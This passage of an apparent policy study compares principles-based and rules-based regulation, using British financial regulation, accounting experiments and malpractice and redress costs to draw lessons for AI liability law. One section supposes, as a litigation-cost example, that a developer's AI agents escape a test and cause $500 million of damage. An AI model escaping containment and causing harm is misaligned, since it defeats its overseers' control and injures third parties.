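The FSA's handbook set out 11 Principles for Businesses, each a sentence or two long. One required firms to keep adequate financial resources, and another to treat customers fairly. The accompanying detailed rules ran to several thousand pages, as the legal scholar Julia Black (2010) notes in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*. Many of those rules implemented European Union law, so the FSA couldn't delete them. It did cut its rules on money laundering to two pages and relied on an industry group's guidance instead.

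Principles and rules can make up for each other's weaknesses. When a firm exploits a gap between two rules without breaking either, a principle gives the regulator a basis for a case that the rules alone would not. Detailed rules settle common situations without a debate about what "fair" means.

In 2007 the FSA gave four reasons for relying more on principles. Detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as selling people unsuitable financial products. Principles would last longer in a fast-changing market. Senior managers and small firms could understand them more easily than a mass of detailed requirements. A long rulebook also encouraged firms to follow the letter of the rules and neglect their purpose.

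The claim that principles are accessible is only partly convincing. A manager can easily read "treat customers fairly" but may need a lawyer to find out whether a particular sales commission is fair. Kaplow's comparison of costs predicts this difficulty, though it gives more support to the claim that principles last longer.

Principles also appealed to politicians. London and New York were competing for international financial business, and British politicians presented flexible regulation as a reason to choose London. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes a report commissioned by New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer, which recommended that the United States adopt principles of its own.

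### Principles on paper and in practice

Black distinguishes formal principles-based regulation, which concerns the rulebook, from substantive principles-based regulation, which concerns how supervisors behave. A regulator can have principles in its rulebook and still supervise firms by ticking boxes, or it can apply a highly detailed rulebook flexibly, with its purpose in mind. The securities regulator in British Columbia, Canada, had only the substantive kind. A law that would have given it principles never came into force, so it changed how it monitored firms and enforced the existing rules.

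Substantive principles-based regulation has one or more of five features:

- officials and firms repeatedly discuss what a requirement means in the light of its purpose
- enforcement takes account of a firm's attitude and behaviour
- supervisors look at results as well as procedures
- firms take on more of the work of deciding how to comply
- the regulator deliberately relies on firms' own management and controls

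Enforcement needs this flexibility because a firm that has to interpret a principle may get it wrong in good faith. If the regulator punishes every wrong guess, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and the principles will gradually matter less. Black adds that it matters a great deal who has the final say over interpretation. Under the FSA, the ordinary courts rarely did, because the authority had extensive enforcement powers of its own and firms appealed to a specialist tribunal. An American AI developer would be much more likely to have a judge or jury interpret its duties.

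### Northern Rock and the light touch

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that relied heavily on borrowing from other financial institutions. When those institutions cut their lending in the summer of 2007, Northern Rock had to ask the Bank of England for emergency support, and customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

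The FSA was supposed to supervise Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, which should have let officials see risks as they emerged. But Black, drawing on the FSA's internal audit, reports that supervision was remote and occasional. The FSA had ranked the bank as relatively low impact, and the organisation as a whole assumed that far more monitoring was going on than really was. Parliament's Treasury Committee, quoted by Black, called the episode a "substantial failure of regulation".

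The wording of the Principles didn't cause this failure. They required firms to keep adequate financial resources, which was broad enough for a supervisor to ask how Northern Rock would survive if its lenders withdrew. But the Principles had little influence on which questions supervisors asked. The FSA directed its supervision with a separate risk-scoring system, designed by a different part of the organisation, and generally turned to the Principles only when considering enforcement after something had gone wrong.

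Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chair in 2008, gave the Treasury Committee a broader explanation in February 2009. Regulators in Britain and elsewhere had believed that markets corrected themselves and that firms were best placed to manage their own risks. Supervisors therefore checked that a bank had proper procedures and reporting lines, and left its business strategy to its managers. Politicians reinforced this attitude. Turner said nobody pressed the FSA to look harder at banks' business models, and he paraphrased the pressure it did face as "Can you not make your regulation a bit more light touch?"

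Turner's account is credible, although he arrived after the failure and had an interest in spreading the blame. The rivalry with New York gave politicians a motive, and he pointed to speeches from both sides of the House of Commons.

After the crisis, the FSA adopted what it called intensive supervision of the largest firms. Officials would judge senior managers' decisions for themselves and demand changes to any that looked dangerous. The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30%. It also began to interview candidates for the most influential jobs in financial firms, where previously it had mostly checked for things like criminal convictions. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 candidates.

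Penalties became tougher too. Fines rose by 53% in 2009–10. Under a policy announced in March 2010, a firm could be fined up to 20% of its revenue from the business involved in a breach, and an individual up to 40% of their pay from the relevant job. The FSA had already begun to pursue executives personally. In May 2008 it fined the chief executive of Land of Leather, a furniture retailer, £14,000 for letting untrained staff sell insurance, and fined the company £210,000.

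Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, explained the change of attitude by saying that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The Principles themselves stayed in force, and the rulebook hardly changed in character. Black's figures measure how hard the FSA worked, so they can't show that banks became safer. No crisis of the same size tested the new approach before the government abolished the FSA in 2013.

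### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA was already supervising some firms intensively before the crisis. In 2006 it launched Treating Customers Fairly, an initiative based almost entirely on the principle of that name. It set six outcomes that firms had to achieve in their dealings with ordinary consumers. Firms had to collect evidence that they were achieving these outcomes, partly by sending people posing as customers to test their sales teams. They also had to show that they treated customers fairly at every stage, from product design and sales commissions to the handling of customers after the sale.

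Many firms wanted to use customer satisfaction surveys to prove that they had sold suitable products. The FSA replied that customers often can't judge a complicated financial product, so they may be happy with one that doesn't suit them. The dispute left the general meaning of "fairly" unsettled, but firms learned that a satisfaction survey wasn't enough. A vague duty can gain content in this way without a court. Users' ratings of a chatbot's medical advice have the same weakness as the surveys, since a patient may like an answer that is wrong.

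The FSA also became more willing to punish firms for breaching a principle when they had broken no detailed rule. Its first leaders had assured firms that it would not do this, but 30% of its enforcement actions in 2006–07 were based solely on principles, and 44% were the following year. The share could have risen because the FSA brought fewer cases of other kinds.

The FSA supervised sales to consumers closely but was deferential to large banks. Black explains the difference by pointing out that Britain had a long history of financial mis-selling and that consumers are also voters. Firms that sell to British households also can't easily do so from another country, whereas a large bank could move its international business to New York.

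Black gives no evidence that Treating Customers Fairly left customers better off. The coalition government that took office in 2010 criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to consumers, and banks later had to compensate millions of people for payment protection insurance, much of it sold in these years. The initiative shows that a regulator can use a vague principle to make heavy demands on firms, but it is much weaker evidence that such demands prevent harm.

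### What the comparison can identify

Black argues that if Treating Customers Fairly was what the FSA meant by principles-based regulation, then the FSA was arguably "not principles based enough". It had asked insurance sellers to prove that they achieved good results but had never asked the same of large banks.

Regulating by principles does not necessarily produce lax supervision. The UK's Financial Services Authority applied the same Principles strictly to some firms and leniently to others, and after 2008 it applied them much more strictly to the banks it had once left alone. The wording of the Principles therefore did not determine how closely officials supervised firms.

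But "not principles-based enough" describes only part of what went wrong. Two of Black's five features are that firms decide how to comply and that the regulator relies on their management. The FSA's supervision of large banks had plenty of both, but it lacked attention to results and a willingness to challenge managers' answers. A defender of principles who counts only the demanding features can explain away any failure by saying the regulator didn't follow the approach properly.

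The two groups of firms also differed in ways unrelated to supervision. A regulator can find out within days how a sales team treats customers by sending in someone who poses as one, but it can't use that method to learn how a bank would cope if its lenders stopped lending. Poor sales practices also produce complaints every week, while a bank may take the same dangerous risk for years without any visible loss. Even if consumers had fared better than bank depositors, part of the reason might have been that harm to them was easier to see.

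Detailed rules failed in the crisis as well. Long, precise international rules set how much capital banks had to hold as a cushion against losses. In June 2007, less than three months before the run, the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to apply a new version of those rules, and the bank announced that it had capital to spare. The rules measured how much the bank might lose on its loans, but its problem was that it could no longer borrow. Black calls the crisis a global experiment in regulatory techniques and concludes that "all of them failed at least once".

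If every technique failed, lawmakers can't use the crisis to judge whether rules or principles are better. The British record mainly shows the effect of changing supervision and politics together while keeping the same wording, so its most useful evidence for AI is about supervision. An official who only checks that a developer follows its published framework under California's SB 53 would repeat the FSA's mistake of checking a bank's procedures without questioning its strategy. None of the AI statutes described earlier lets a regulator interview and reject a frontier developer's executives, as the FSA did with bank executives. Developers can also threaten to move, as banks could.

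Black believes that principles-based regulation depends above all on trust, and that the financial crisis may have fatally damaged it by destroying that trust. But under Treating Customers Fairly, the FSA demanded evidence at every stage, which suggests that a regulator needs to trust firms less than Black implies. Firms probably do need to trust the regulator not to punish them heavily for an honest misreading.

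### What vague wording does to accountants

Experiments with accountants come closer to isolating the effect of wording, because researchers can give people the same decision under standards of different precision. (In accounting, a "standard" is a published requirement for preparing accounts, which may be either a rule or a principle in the legal sense.)

Many of these experiments grew out of lease accounting. For decades, American rules treated a long lease much like a purchase with borrowed money, so the company had to show the debt on its balance sheet. One test was whether the lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life. A company that needed a machine with a ten-year life could lease it for seven years and five months, just under the limit, and keep the debt off its balance sheet if the lease met none of the other tests. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based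 versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, note that regulators were considering principles-based standards to reduce this kind of opportunism.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers. Officers applying a less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively (broadly, to choose the treatment that flatters the company) than those applying a more precise one. They also agreed with one another more, which is surprising because Diver expected people to disagree more about a vague requirement than about a clear one.

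The researchers also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. A strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the imprecise one. One plausible explanation is that a finance chief can defend a decision by pointing to a numerical limit, and only a determined committee will challenge that defence. Under an imprecise standard, the finance chief has no such defence and has to worry about how an auditor or court will later judge the decision, whoever sits on the committee.

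Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, tested 96 senior accounting students and found that those with a motive to report aggressively were more likely to do so under rules than under principles. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* reports that existing evidence does not support the common expectation that precise requirements leave fewer opportunities to manipulate earnings. Managers tend to use the rules to design transactions that serve their own interests.

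*The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* makes a respectable argument on the other side, based on the theory of motivated reasoning, which holds that people interpret unclear matters in the way that suits them. The paper predicts that when people earn more by reporting aggressively, leeway in a rule's wording or in the facts will make their judgements more biased. An executive with a large bonus at stake may honestly come to believe that a generous reading is reasonable.

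The experiments also leave out most of what went wrong at the FSA. Chief financial officers expect auditors and investors to examine their accounts, and they bring that expectation into an experiment. A vague standard that nobody applies would probably not restrain them in the same way. The participants also did not have years to learn what the authorities would tolerate. Despite these limits, the results are a good reason to distrust a numerical threshold in AI law when a developer can easily work around it, for instance by ending a training run just below 10²⁶ operations.

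### The Consumer Duty

In 2013 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the supervision of how British financial firms treat their customers. In 2023 it introduced the Consumer Duty, which requires more of firms than treating customers fairly. Its central principle, the twelfth in the handbook, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A chapter of more detailed obligations accompanies it. Firms have to consider whether a product meets its buyers' needs and offers fair value, whether customers understand it, and whether they get support when something goes wrong.

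The FCA's newsletter *Enforcement Watch 2* (July 2026) describes the Duty's first three years. The FCA initially gave firms time to adapt and opened its first investigation in August 2024. By July 2026 it had 11 open investigations, up from the six reported in the previous edition, and had ordered about 30 outside expert reviews that referred to the Duty. One investigation concerns a travel insurer that may have "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. Another concerns a small financial adviser that may not have assessed, or kept records of, whether it gave customers fair value.

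Most of the FCA's work never reaches a formal investigation. It intervened with firms 382 times in the last financial year, though not always under the Duty. Its measures ranged from a conversation to a ban on new business. After it reviewed how insurers valued vehicles, about 270,000 motorists were due to receive a total of £200 million, or roughly £740 each. A fund manager that couldn't show it was giving investors fair value agreed to stop accepting new investors, and later went into liquidation.

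These interventions can stop harm much sooner than a lawsuit, but other firms learn less from them than from a reasoned ruling. The newsletter describes no completed enforcement case under the Duty. After three years, precedent had barely begun to clarify the Duty. The FCA has tried to compensate by publishing examples of good and poor practice. In August 2026 it added examples for smaller firms, according to *Consumer Duty good practice* (2026) by the vehicle rental association BVRLA.

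The FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, reports evidence that in some areas firms are applying the Duty "more widely, and more intensively, than intended". The problem is worst in wholesale markets, where firms deal with other firms, and in long chains of companies between a product's maker and its buyer. A commentary on the legal analysis website Mondaq explains that firms became more cautious because they had to judge for themselves how the Duty applied to them.

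Black wrote in 2008 that principles give firms the freedom to innovate, but that uncertainty about what enforcers will accept can make firms conservative. Calfee and Craswell's model can produce the same caution.

Other firms have done too little. Investment Week's *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks* (2026) reported that a July 2026 review found some firms' systems for monitoring results weren't clearly focused on customers' outcomes or the risk of harm. The same month, Professional Adviser's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026) reported that firms had taken "encouraging steps" for vulnerable clients but still needed to consider how to meet these clients' needs. One vague duty can therefore make firms in one part of an industry too cautious and leave those in another not cautious enough, and relaxing it for everyone will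 make the second problem worse.

The FCA's proposals are narrower than that. They would remove customers outside the UK from the Duty, make its boundaries clearer, and explain when one firm in a chain can rely on another's work. The FCA expects to make any new rules in early 2027. *Consumer Duty refined*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, traces the proposals to a September 2025 FCA report and says the FCA consulted industry extensively beforehand. The FCA also says the proposals support the government's aims of economic growth and global competitiveness. Firms do seem to have been confused about where the Duty applied, but the FCA is also under pressure to help London compete, as the FSA was before the crisis.

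The FCA has also been reviewing which of its older requirements it still needs now that the Duty exists. Some lawyers worry about replacing rules this way. Law360's *FCA's Mortgage Rules Revamp Could Boost Misselling Risk* reports warnings that a proposed rewrite of the mortgage rules could lead home buyers to make poor decisions and expose them to mis-selling.

### The Duty applied to AI

British financial firms already use AI under the Consumer Duty, without separate AI rules. Some respondents to a consultation on financial advice asked the FCA for defined standards on the transparency, suitability and liability of AI-generated advice. The FCA answered that its existing framework could handle the risks, as Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reports. But in January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised regulators for a "wait and see"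 approach and asked the FCA to publish detailed guidance on AI and consumer protection by the end of the year, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*.

In July 2026 Sheldon Mills completed *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), on AI in consumer finance, for the FCA's board. It drew on 140 written submissions and found that respondents wanted clarity on how to interpret the existing requirements rather than a new system. Mills helped to create the Consumer Duty, and established firms may prefer a regime they have already paid to understand, so their approval is only modest evidence that it works. The review is more informative about where the Duty begins to fail. It distinguishes five levels of AI autonomy by the role left for a person.

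| Person's role | What the AI does | How well the Consumer Duty works |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Well, with some questions about fair value and suitability |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Consent, understanding and fair value become harder to prove |
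| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Good outcomes may be difficult to prove, and the existing form of consent may be inadequate |

The words "good outcomes" apply as easily to an AI agent as to a human adviser. At the higher levels, the difficulty is getting evidence. An agent that manages someone's savings may make thousands of small decisions, and the customer may lose money before noticing a problem. If the customer agreed to the arrangement just once a year earlier, it is hard to say which of those decisions they understood.

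A related British regime makes named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm's business and requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Mills argues that this can restrain a firm that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing fast. But a manager who can't see how an AI agent reaches its decisions may struggle to show that they controlled it, and respondents asked for clearer guidance on which steps are reasonable.

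The FCA has since added guidance. *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervision and from trials with firms. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out what the FCA expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in finance. Mills also recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to detect harm across many firms at once, while keeping human oversight of any decision to intervene.

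## What judging after the fact costs

A broad duty costs little to write, but applying it costs money each time a court or ombudsman decides a case. Kaplow treated this cost as a single figure when he compared rules and standards, although it has several parts. Investigators and experts have to establish what happened, and lawyers on both sides charge for arguing about it. The injured person waits for compensation while the firm sets money aside for a bill it can't predict. Courts and ombudsmen also get some cases wrong, making a careful firm pay or letting a careless one avoid paying.

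### The price of a malpractice claim

The best measurements come from American medicine. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five liability insurers. The doctors read the insurer's file and the medical records, then judged on a six-point scale whether a medical error had caused the injury. The researchers compared these judgements with the compensation the patients received.

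The outcome matched the reviewers' view in 73% of claims. In 16%, the reviewers thought an error had injured the patient, but the patient got nothing. In about 10%, the insurer paid although the reviewers found no error or no injury.

| Reviewers' view of the evidence that an error caused the injury | Share of claims paid |
|---|---|
| Little or none | 19% |
| Slight to modest | 32% |
| Close call, probably no error | 52% |
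| Close call, probably an error | 61% |
| Moderate to strong | 72% |
| Virtually certain | 84% |

The system separated clear cases fairly well, but the outcomes of close cases were nearly random. A doctor who barely met the standard of care was only nine percentage points less likely to face a payment than one who barely missed it. Early AI cases would probably include many close ones, because courts have not yet said what a careful developer does.

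On average, five years passed between the injury and the end of the claim, and a third of claims took six years or more. The insurers spent $376 million on compensation and $73 million on defending the claims. The researchers assumed that patients' lawyers took their usual 35% of the compensation, or $132 million. Administration cost $204 million, or roughly $142,000 per claim, in 2004 dollars. That total equals 54% of the compensation and about 46% of everything the insurers spent.

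Eliminating claims that involved no error would save little of this, because they accounted for at most 16% of total spending. Insurers spent an average of $113,000 defending a claim that went to a verdict, compared with $42,000 on one that didn't. Yet the paper's figures imply that verdicts matched the reviewers' view about 70% of the time, slightly less often than out-of-court results did. This doesn't prove that trials are less accurate, because harder cases may be more likely to reach trial.

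These figures have weaknesses. The reviewers looked for medical error, which is close to negligence but not the same thing. They also knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgement and made the system look more accurate than it was. The cost figures leave out defensive medicine and the time doctors spent away from patients.

The sample also included only people who had made a claim. By far the most common failure is that an injured person never makes one, so nobody judges the case. If about 2% of people injured by negligent care make a claim, as Jotwell reports, and 73% of claims involving an error succeed, only about 1.5% of people injured by negligent care receive compensation.

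### Payment protection insurance

British regulators have had to apply vague duties to far more cases than any malpractice system has. They did so with complaints about payment protection insurance (PPI), which was supposed to cover loan or credit card payments if the borrower couldn't work. New Law Journal's *Customer satisfaction* (2011) reported that many customers complained that they could never have claimed on their policy, or that a bank had sold it to them without their knowledge.

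The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. In July 2008 it referred the problem to the FSA instead of continuing to decide these complaints one at a time, according to Summer's *Payment protection insurance*. The measures the FSA published in August 2010 required banks to assess past sales against the Principles as well as the detailed rules. *Banks lose crucial PPI judicial review* (Anker, 2011) explained that banks also had to contact and compensate people who had never complained.

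The British Bankers' Association asked the High Court to strike the measures down. Insurance Age's *Banks lose PPI legal challenge* summarises the association's case that the FSA and the ombudsman had exceeded their powers by using high-level principles to set standards for selling PPI. Detailed rules already covered those sales. The banks also objected to paying compensation through the ombudsman for breaches of a Principle, because customers couldn't sue over such breaches.

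Mr Justice Ouseley rejected the challenge in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (2011). He held that the detailed rules apply the Principles to particular situations but don't cover everything the Principles require, so a bank could follow every specific rule and still owe a customer more. The ombudsman could take the Principles into account because its job is to decide what is fair, whether or not the customer could have won in court. He also found that the FSA's separate statutory power to create compensation schemes did not prevent it from acting as it had.

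A ruling for the banks would have stopped the Principles from covering gaps in the detailed rules, which is one of their main uses. But the banks' complaint was reasonable, since many of them learned what fairness required only years after the sales.

In May 2011, almost three years after the ombudsman's referral, the association decided not to appeal. By then customers had made more than 1.5 million complaints about PPI, according to the FSA. One judgment settled the main legal question for all of them, although banks still had to examine individual sales.

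Nobody had a good idea of what the final bill would be. Fountain Court (2011), a group of barristers, reported an estimate that the FSA's measures would cost the industry between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. By the end of 2019, banks had paid about £38 billion in PPI compensation. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the £38 billion includes later claims over undisclosed commission and payments that banks would have made anyway. Even so, a bank that had budgeted from the 2011 estimate would have set aside far too little.

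### The ombudsman's "fair and reasonable" test

An ombudsman decides each complaint according to what is, in their opinion, "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". They consider the law and the regulator's rules but do not have to reach the result a court would. The service received nearly 306,000 new complaints in 2024/25 and around 210,000 in 2025/26, and expects 199,000 in 2026/27, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026).

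Customers pay nothing to use the Financial Ombudsman Service. A firm normally pays £680 for each case, win or lose, and the industry also pays a yearly levy of £86 million. The service plans to resolve 266,500 cases in 2026/27, so the levy adds about £320 per case and brings the total to roughly £1,000, excluding firms' own staff costs. Brown reported in *FOS to cut case fee costs and levy bill by £60m* that cases took an average of 4.8 months in 2022/23. The average later fell.

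An American malpractice claim costs more than a hundred times as much, but much of the difference comes from the higher stakes. More than a quarter of the claims that Studdert and colleagues studied involved a death, and establishing why a patient died takes far more evidence than checking how a bank sold an insurance policy.

Even small fees affect who complains. Claims companies and other professional representatives now pay the service £260 when they lose a case and £80 when they win. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that they have brought fewer complaints, with better evidence, since the fees began.

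The service keeps its costs down partly by not letting either side appeal to a court against the ombudsman's view of what was fair. Decisions are not supposed to set precedents, but firms study them for clues about how the next complaint will turn out. According to the UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), this means the ombudsman can act as a "quasi-regulator", setting standards without the consultation that the FCA must carry out.

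The government proposed reforms in July 2025 and confirmed most of them in March 2026. An ombudsman would have to find that a firm acted fairly if it complied with the relevant FCA rules. If a rule was ambiguous, the ombudsman would ask the FCA what it meant, and the FCA would have 30 days to respond. The reforms would also bar most complaints about events more than ten years old. These changes need legislation, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) was still before the House of Commons on 27 November. Since October, without new legislation, the ombudsman has had wider power to dismiss complaints that another body could handle better, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026) explains.

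The new test would turn part of a standard into a rule, and it could undo some of the effect of the 2011 judgment. Suppose a bank follows all the detailed rules but still treats a customer unfairly. The bank would lose, as before, if the Principles and the Consumer Duty count as relevant FCA rules, but it may win if they don't. The government intends to take a power to exclude particular rules from the test. It mentions the Principles and the Duty as rules that may need different treatment, but it hasn't decided how to treat them.

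A critic quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Debate* argued that the ombudsman would have to side with firms that "ticked the right boxes". The House of Lords nevertheless rejected an alternative clause by 144 votes to 59. Decisions would probably become easier to predict, but the customers most likely to lose out are those a firm treated badly in a way no one had thought of when writing the rules.

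### Car loans and a £9 billion formula

In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on three car loans for which lenders had paid dealers commission. It rejected the argument that the dealers owed their customers a duty of loyalty. But it found that one lender's relationship with a customer, Marcus Johnson, was "unfair" under consumer credit law, partly because an undisclosed commission was about a quarter of the loan. Lenders had made millions of other agreements with smaller commissions or different terms, and the court didn't specify exactly where unfairness began.

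The FCA answered with a formula. Under the scheme it announced in March 2026, described by the FCA (2026), a customer may qualify if the lender failed to disclose any of these arrangements:

- a commission that let the dealer earn more by raising the customer's interest rate
- a commission of at least 39% of the cost of credit and 10% of the loan
- a contract that gave the lender exclusivity or first refusal on the dealer's customers

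Most successful customers would receive the average of the commission and an estimate of their loss, plus interest. For agreements since April 2014, the FCA estimates this loss by adjusting the interest rate by 17%. It expects 12.1 million agreements to be eligible and the average payment to be £829. If three-quarters of eligible customers take part, it expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion.

The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) compares the cost of handling these cases with and without the formula.

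| Cost, excluding compensation | With the scheme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders' costs | £1.65 billion | £7.96 billion |
| Customers' time | £77 million | £251 million |

Handling costs make up about 18% of the lenders' total bill under the scheme. If lenders paid the same compensation without it, handling would make up just over half, a slightly larger share than in American malpractice cases. The FCA designed the scheme and has an interest in showing that it saves money, and the estimate depends on how many customers would otherwise complain. But a saving of roughly this size is plausible, because lenders would no longer have to argue about fairness and loss in each case.

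The formula saves money by ignoring differences between customers, so it again covers some customers it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. A customer whose commission was 38% of the cost of credit gets nothing unless another arrangement applied. Lowering the two commission thresholds to 34% and 9% would make about 430,000 more agreements eligible, and raising them to 44% and 12% would exclude about 410,000.

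Three lenders and a consumer group have challenged the scheme. The lenders say it wrongly makes them presume unfairness and loss, according to the law firm CMS. Gowling WLG, another law firm, notes that some challengers call it too generous to consumers and others call it too generous to lenders.

Parts of the motor finance compensation scheme have been suspended since July 2026. *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, and that lenders don't have to pay compensation under the scheme before the hearing ends. The FCA first paused complaints in January 2024, so many customers will have waited more than three years by then.

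On 26 November 2026 the FCA admitted that it had miscategorised a small group of loans when calculating the 17% figure. It expects an average effect of less than £10 per agreement, according to *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026). Across the roughly nine million agreements likely to receive compensation, £10 each would come to about £90 million. The FCA asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers and told lenders to plan for the possibility of no scheme.

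Lenders have meanwhile set aside around £7.5 billion. The FCA reports that shares in affected lenders listed in the UK rose by between 2% and 30% in the two weeks after the Supreme Court's judgment. That rise gives a rough idea of what the uncertainty had cost them, though some of it must reflect a smaller expected bill rather than relief at having an answer.

### What makes a case cheap to judge

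Suppose that a first case costs *F* and *N* similar ones follow. Each of those would cost *j* to judge from scratch, but the first ruling settles a share *s* of what the parties would have argued about. The average cost of the later cases, including their share of the first, is

*F* ÷ *N* + (1 − *s*) × *j*

A £5 million test case might be followed by a million complaints that would each cost £1,000 without the ruling. If the ruling settles 90% of the argument in each complaint, the average cost, including a share of the test case, is £105. If it settles only 10%, the average is £905. The test case adds only £5 per complaint, so its cost hardly matters here, but with ten later complaints it would add £500,000 to each.

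A ruling settles more when the cases have the same facts. The 2011 judgment answered a legal question that arose in nearly every PPI complaint. The Supreme Court's decision about Johnson's loan settled less because it depended on several features of one agreement, and the FCA had to work out the rest. A settlement out of court sets no precedent, and only 15% of the claims in the malpractice study reached a verdict. The equation also leaves out the delay to everyone else's claims while they wait for a test case.

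Records matter just as much. Lenders knew the commission and interest rate on recent loans, so the FCA could calculate compensation for millions of people without interviewing them. Lenders told the FCA they had limited data from before 2014, and for those years it chose an adjustment of 21%, near the middle of a range from 17% to 26%.

Poor access to records can also lead to lawsuits. Studdert and colleagues suggest that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what went wrong until they make a claim and see the evidence. Some of the claims in which reviewers found no error may have been attempts to find out. Hospitals might have avoided those claims by explaining earlier what had happened.

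### One large incident and a million small ones

Suppose an AI developer's agents escape from a test and do $500 million of damage to another company. If each side spent $25 million on lawyers and experts, litigation would cost 10% of the loss, a much smaller share than in a typical malpractice claim. Similar cases may be years apart, so neither side can save much by relying on an earlier ruling. A well-reasoned judgment could still be very valuable to other developers, but there won't be one if the parties settle first.

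Delay would do more damage, because after five years the developer might have retired the model and lost the engineers who ran the test. If the court's experts wanted to repeat the test, they would need the model's weights, the test environment and the agents' logs, all of which the developer holds. Requiring the developer to keep them for several years after a serious incident would cost little compared with the lawsuit. Legislators could specify this rule now, as they could a deadline for reporting incidents.

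The problem is different if a chatbot gives a million people the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit and each loses £200, a total of £200 million. Almost nobody would hire a lawyer over £200, and judging every complaint at the ombudsman's cost of about £1,000 each would cost about £1 billion. Lenders' handling costs under the motor finance scheme are about £136 per eligible agreement. At that rate, handling the chatbot claims would cost about £136 million, or about two-thirds of the harm.

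If a chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer, a regulator could order the company to find the affected users in its logs and pay them a standard sum, which might cost much less than deciding each claim separately. Compensating users would be harder if the chatbot gave each of them different bad advice. A court could decide once whether the company had tested the chatbot properly, but each user would still have to show what it told them, whether they followed the advice and what they lost. Some users would have deleted their conversations, and privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep the rest.

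For small and varied harms, it may therefore be better to penalise the company for the whole practice than to compensate each person. The states suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws have taken this approach. It can deter the company at a fraction of the cost of compensating people individually, but users who lost money may never get it back. It also does not suit the families suing over deaths, because their losses are large enough to justify a full hearing.

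### Cheaper ways to judge

Governments have several ways to make judging cheaper. The table sets out three of them.

| Method | Main saving | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist tribunal | Less time explaining the technology to the judges | The outside view of a jury or general court |
| Ombudsman | Informal procedure and low fees | Full appeals, binding precedents and close testing of evidence |
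| Fixed compensation scheme | No separate argument about fault or loss in each case | Payments that match each person's loss |

A specialist tribunal would suit the large incident best. Judges who had already heard one case about escaped agents would need less explanation in the next, and they could publish reasons that other developers could use. This advantage depends on a steady supply of cases, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. A specialist tribunal can also be slow. The Upper Tribunal, a specialist body for financial regulation, postponed the motor finance hearing to allow for expert evidence, and lawyers said the delay had increased uncertainty for lenders, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*.

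An ombudsman could deal with ordinary complaints about chatbots, such as a company's refusal to honour what its chatbot promised a customer. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service already handles similar complaints about financial firms. An ombudsman would be poorly suited to deciding whether a developer's safety testing was adequate, since the inquiry could take experts months and its result would affect the whole industry. If AI tools reduce the work of reading the evidence, an ombudsman might be able to take on harder cases.

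The United States has combined a specialist tribunal with fixed compensation for vaccine injuries. Congress created the programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose they must appear. A person whose injury fits the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and no claimant has to prove carelessness. Compensation for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000, and a tax on each dose pays for the programme. Claims outside the table require proof of causation and can take years.

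An AI scheme of this kind would need a similar table, but there is barely any evidence to base one on. Doctors can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but researchers would struggle to say how often chatbots cause mental health crises. Like strict liability, a no-fault scheme would also produce no rulings on what careful developers do. A flat levy per user would charge careless developers the same rate as careful ones. Cohen and Dehejia's findings on no-fault car insurance, though uncertain, are a reason to keep some penalty for carelessness alongside the fixed payments.

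## Whether judges agree, and whether AI can judge

A standard can guide a company only if different judges would reach much the same verdict on the same facts. If half of them would call a developer careful and half careless, the developer faces a 50% chance of liability whatever its lawyers advise. Few researchers have tested the common assumption that broad wording causes such disagreement and precise wording prevents it, partly because regulators are reluctant to publish evidence that their inspectors disagree. Some of the best evidence comes from nursing homes.

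### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

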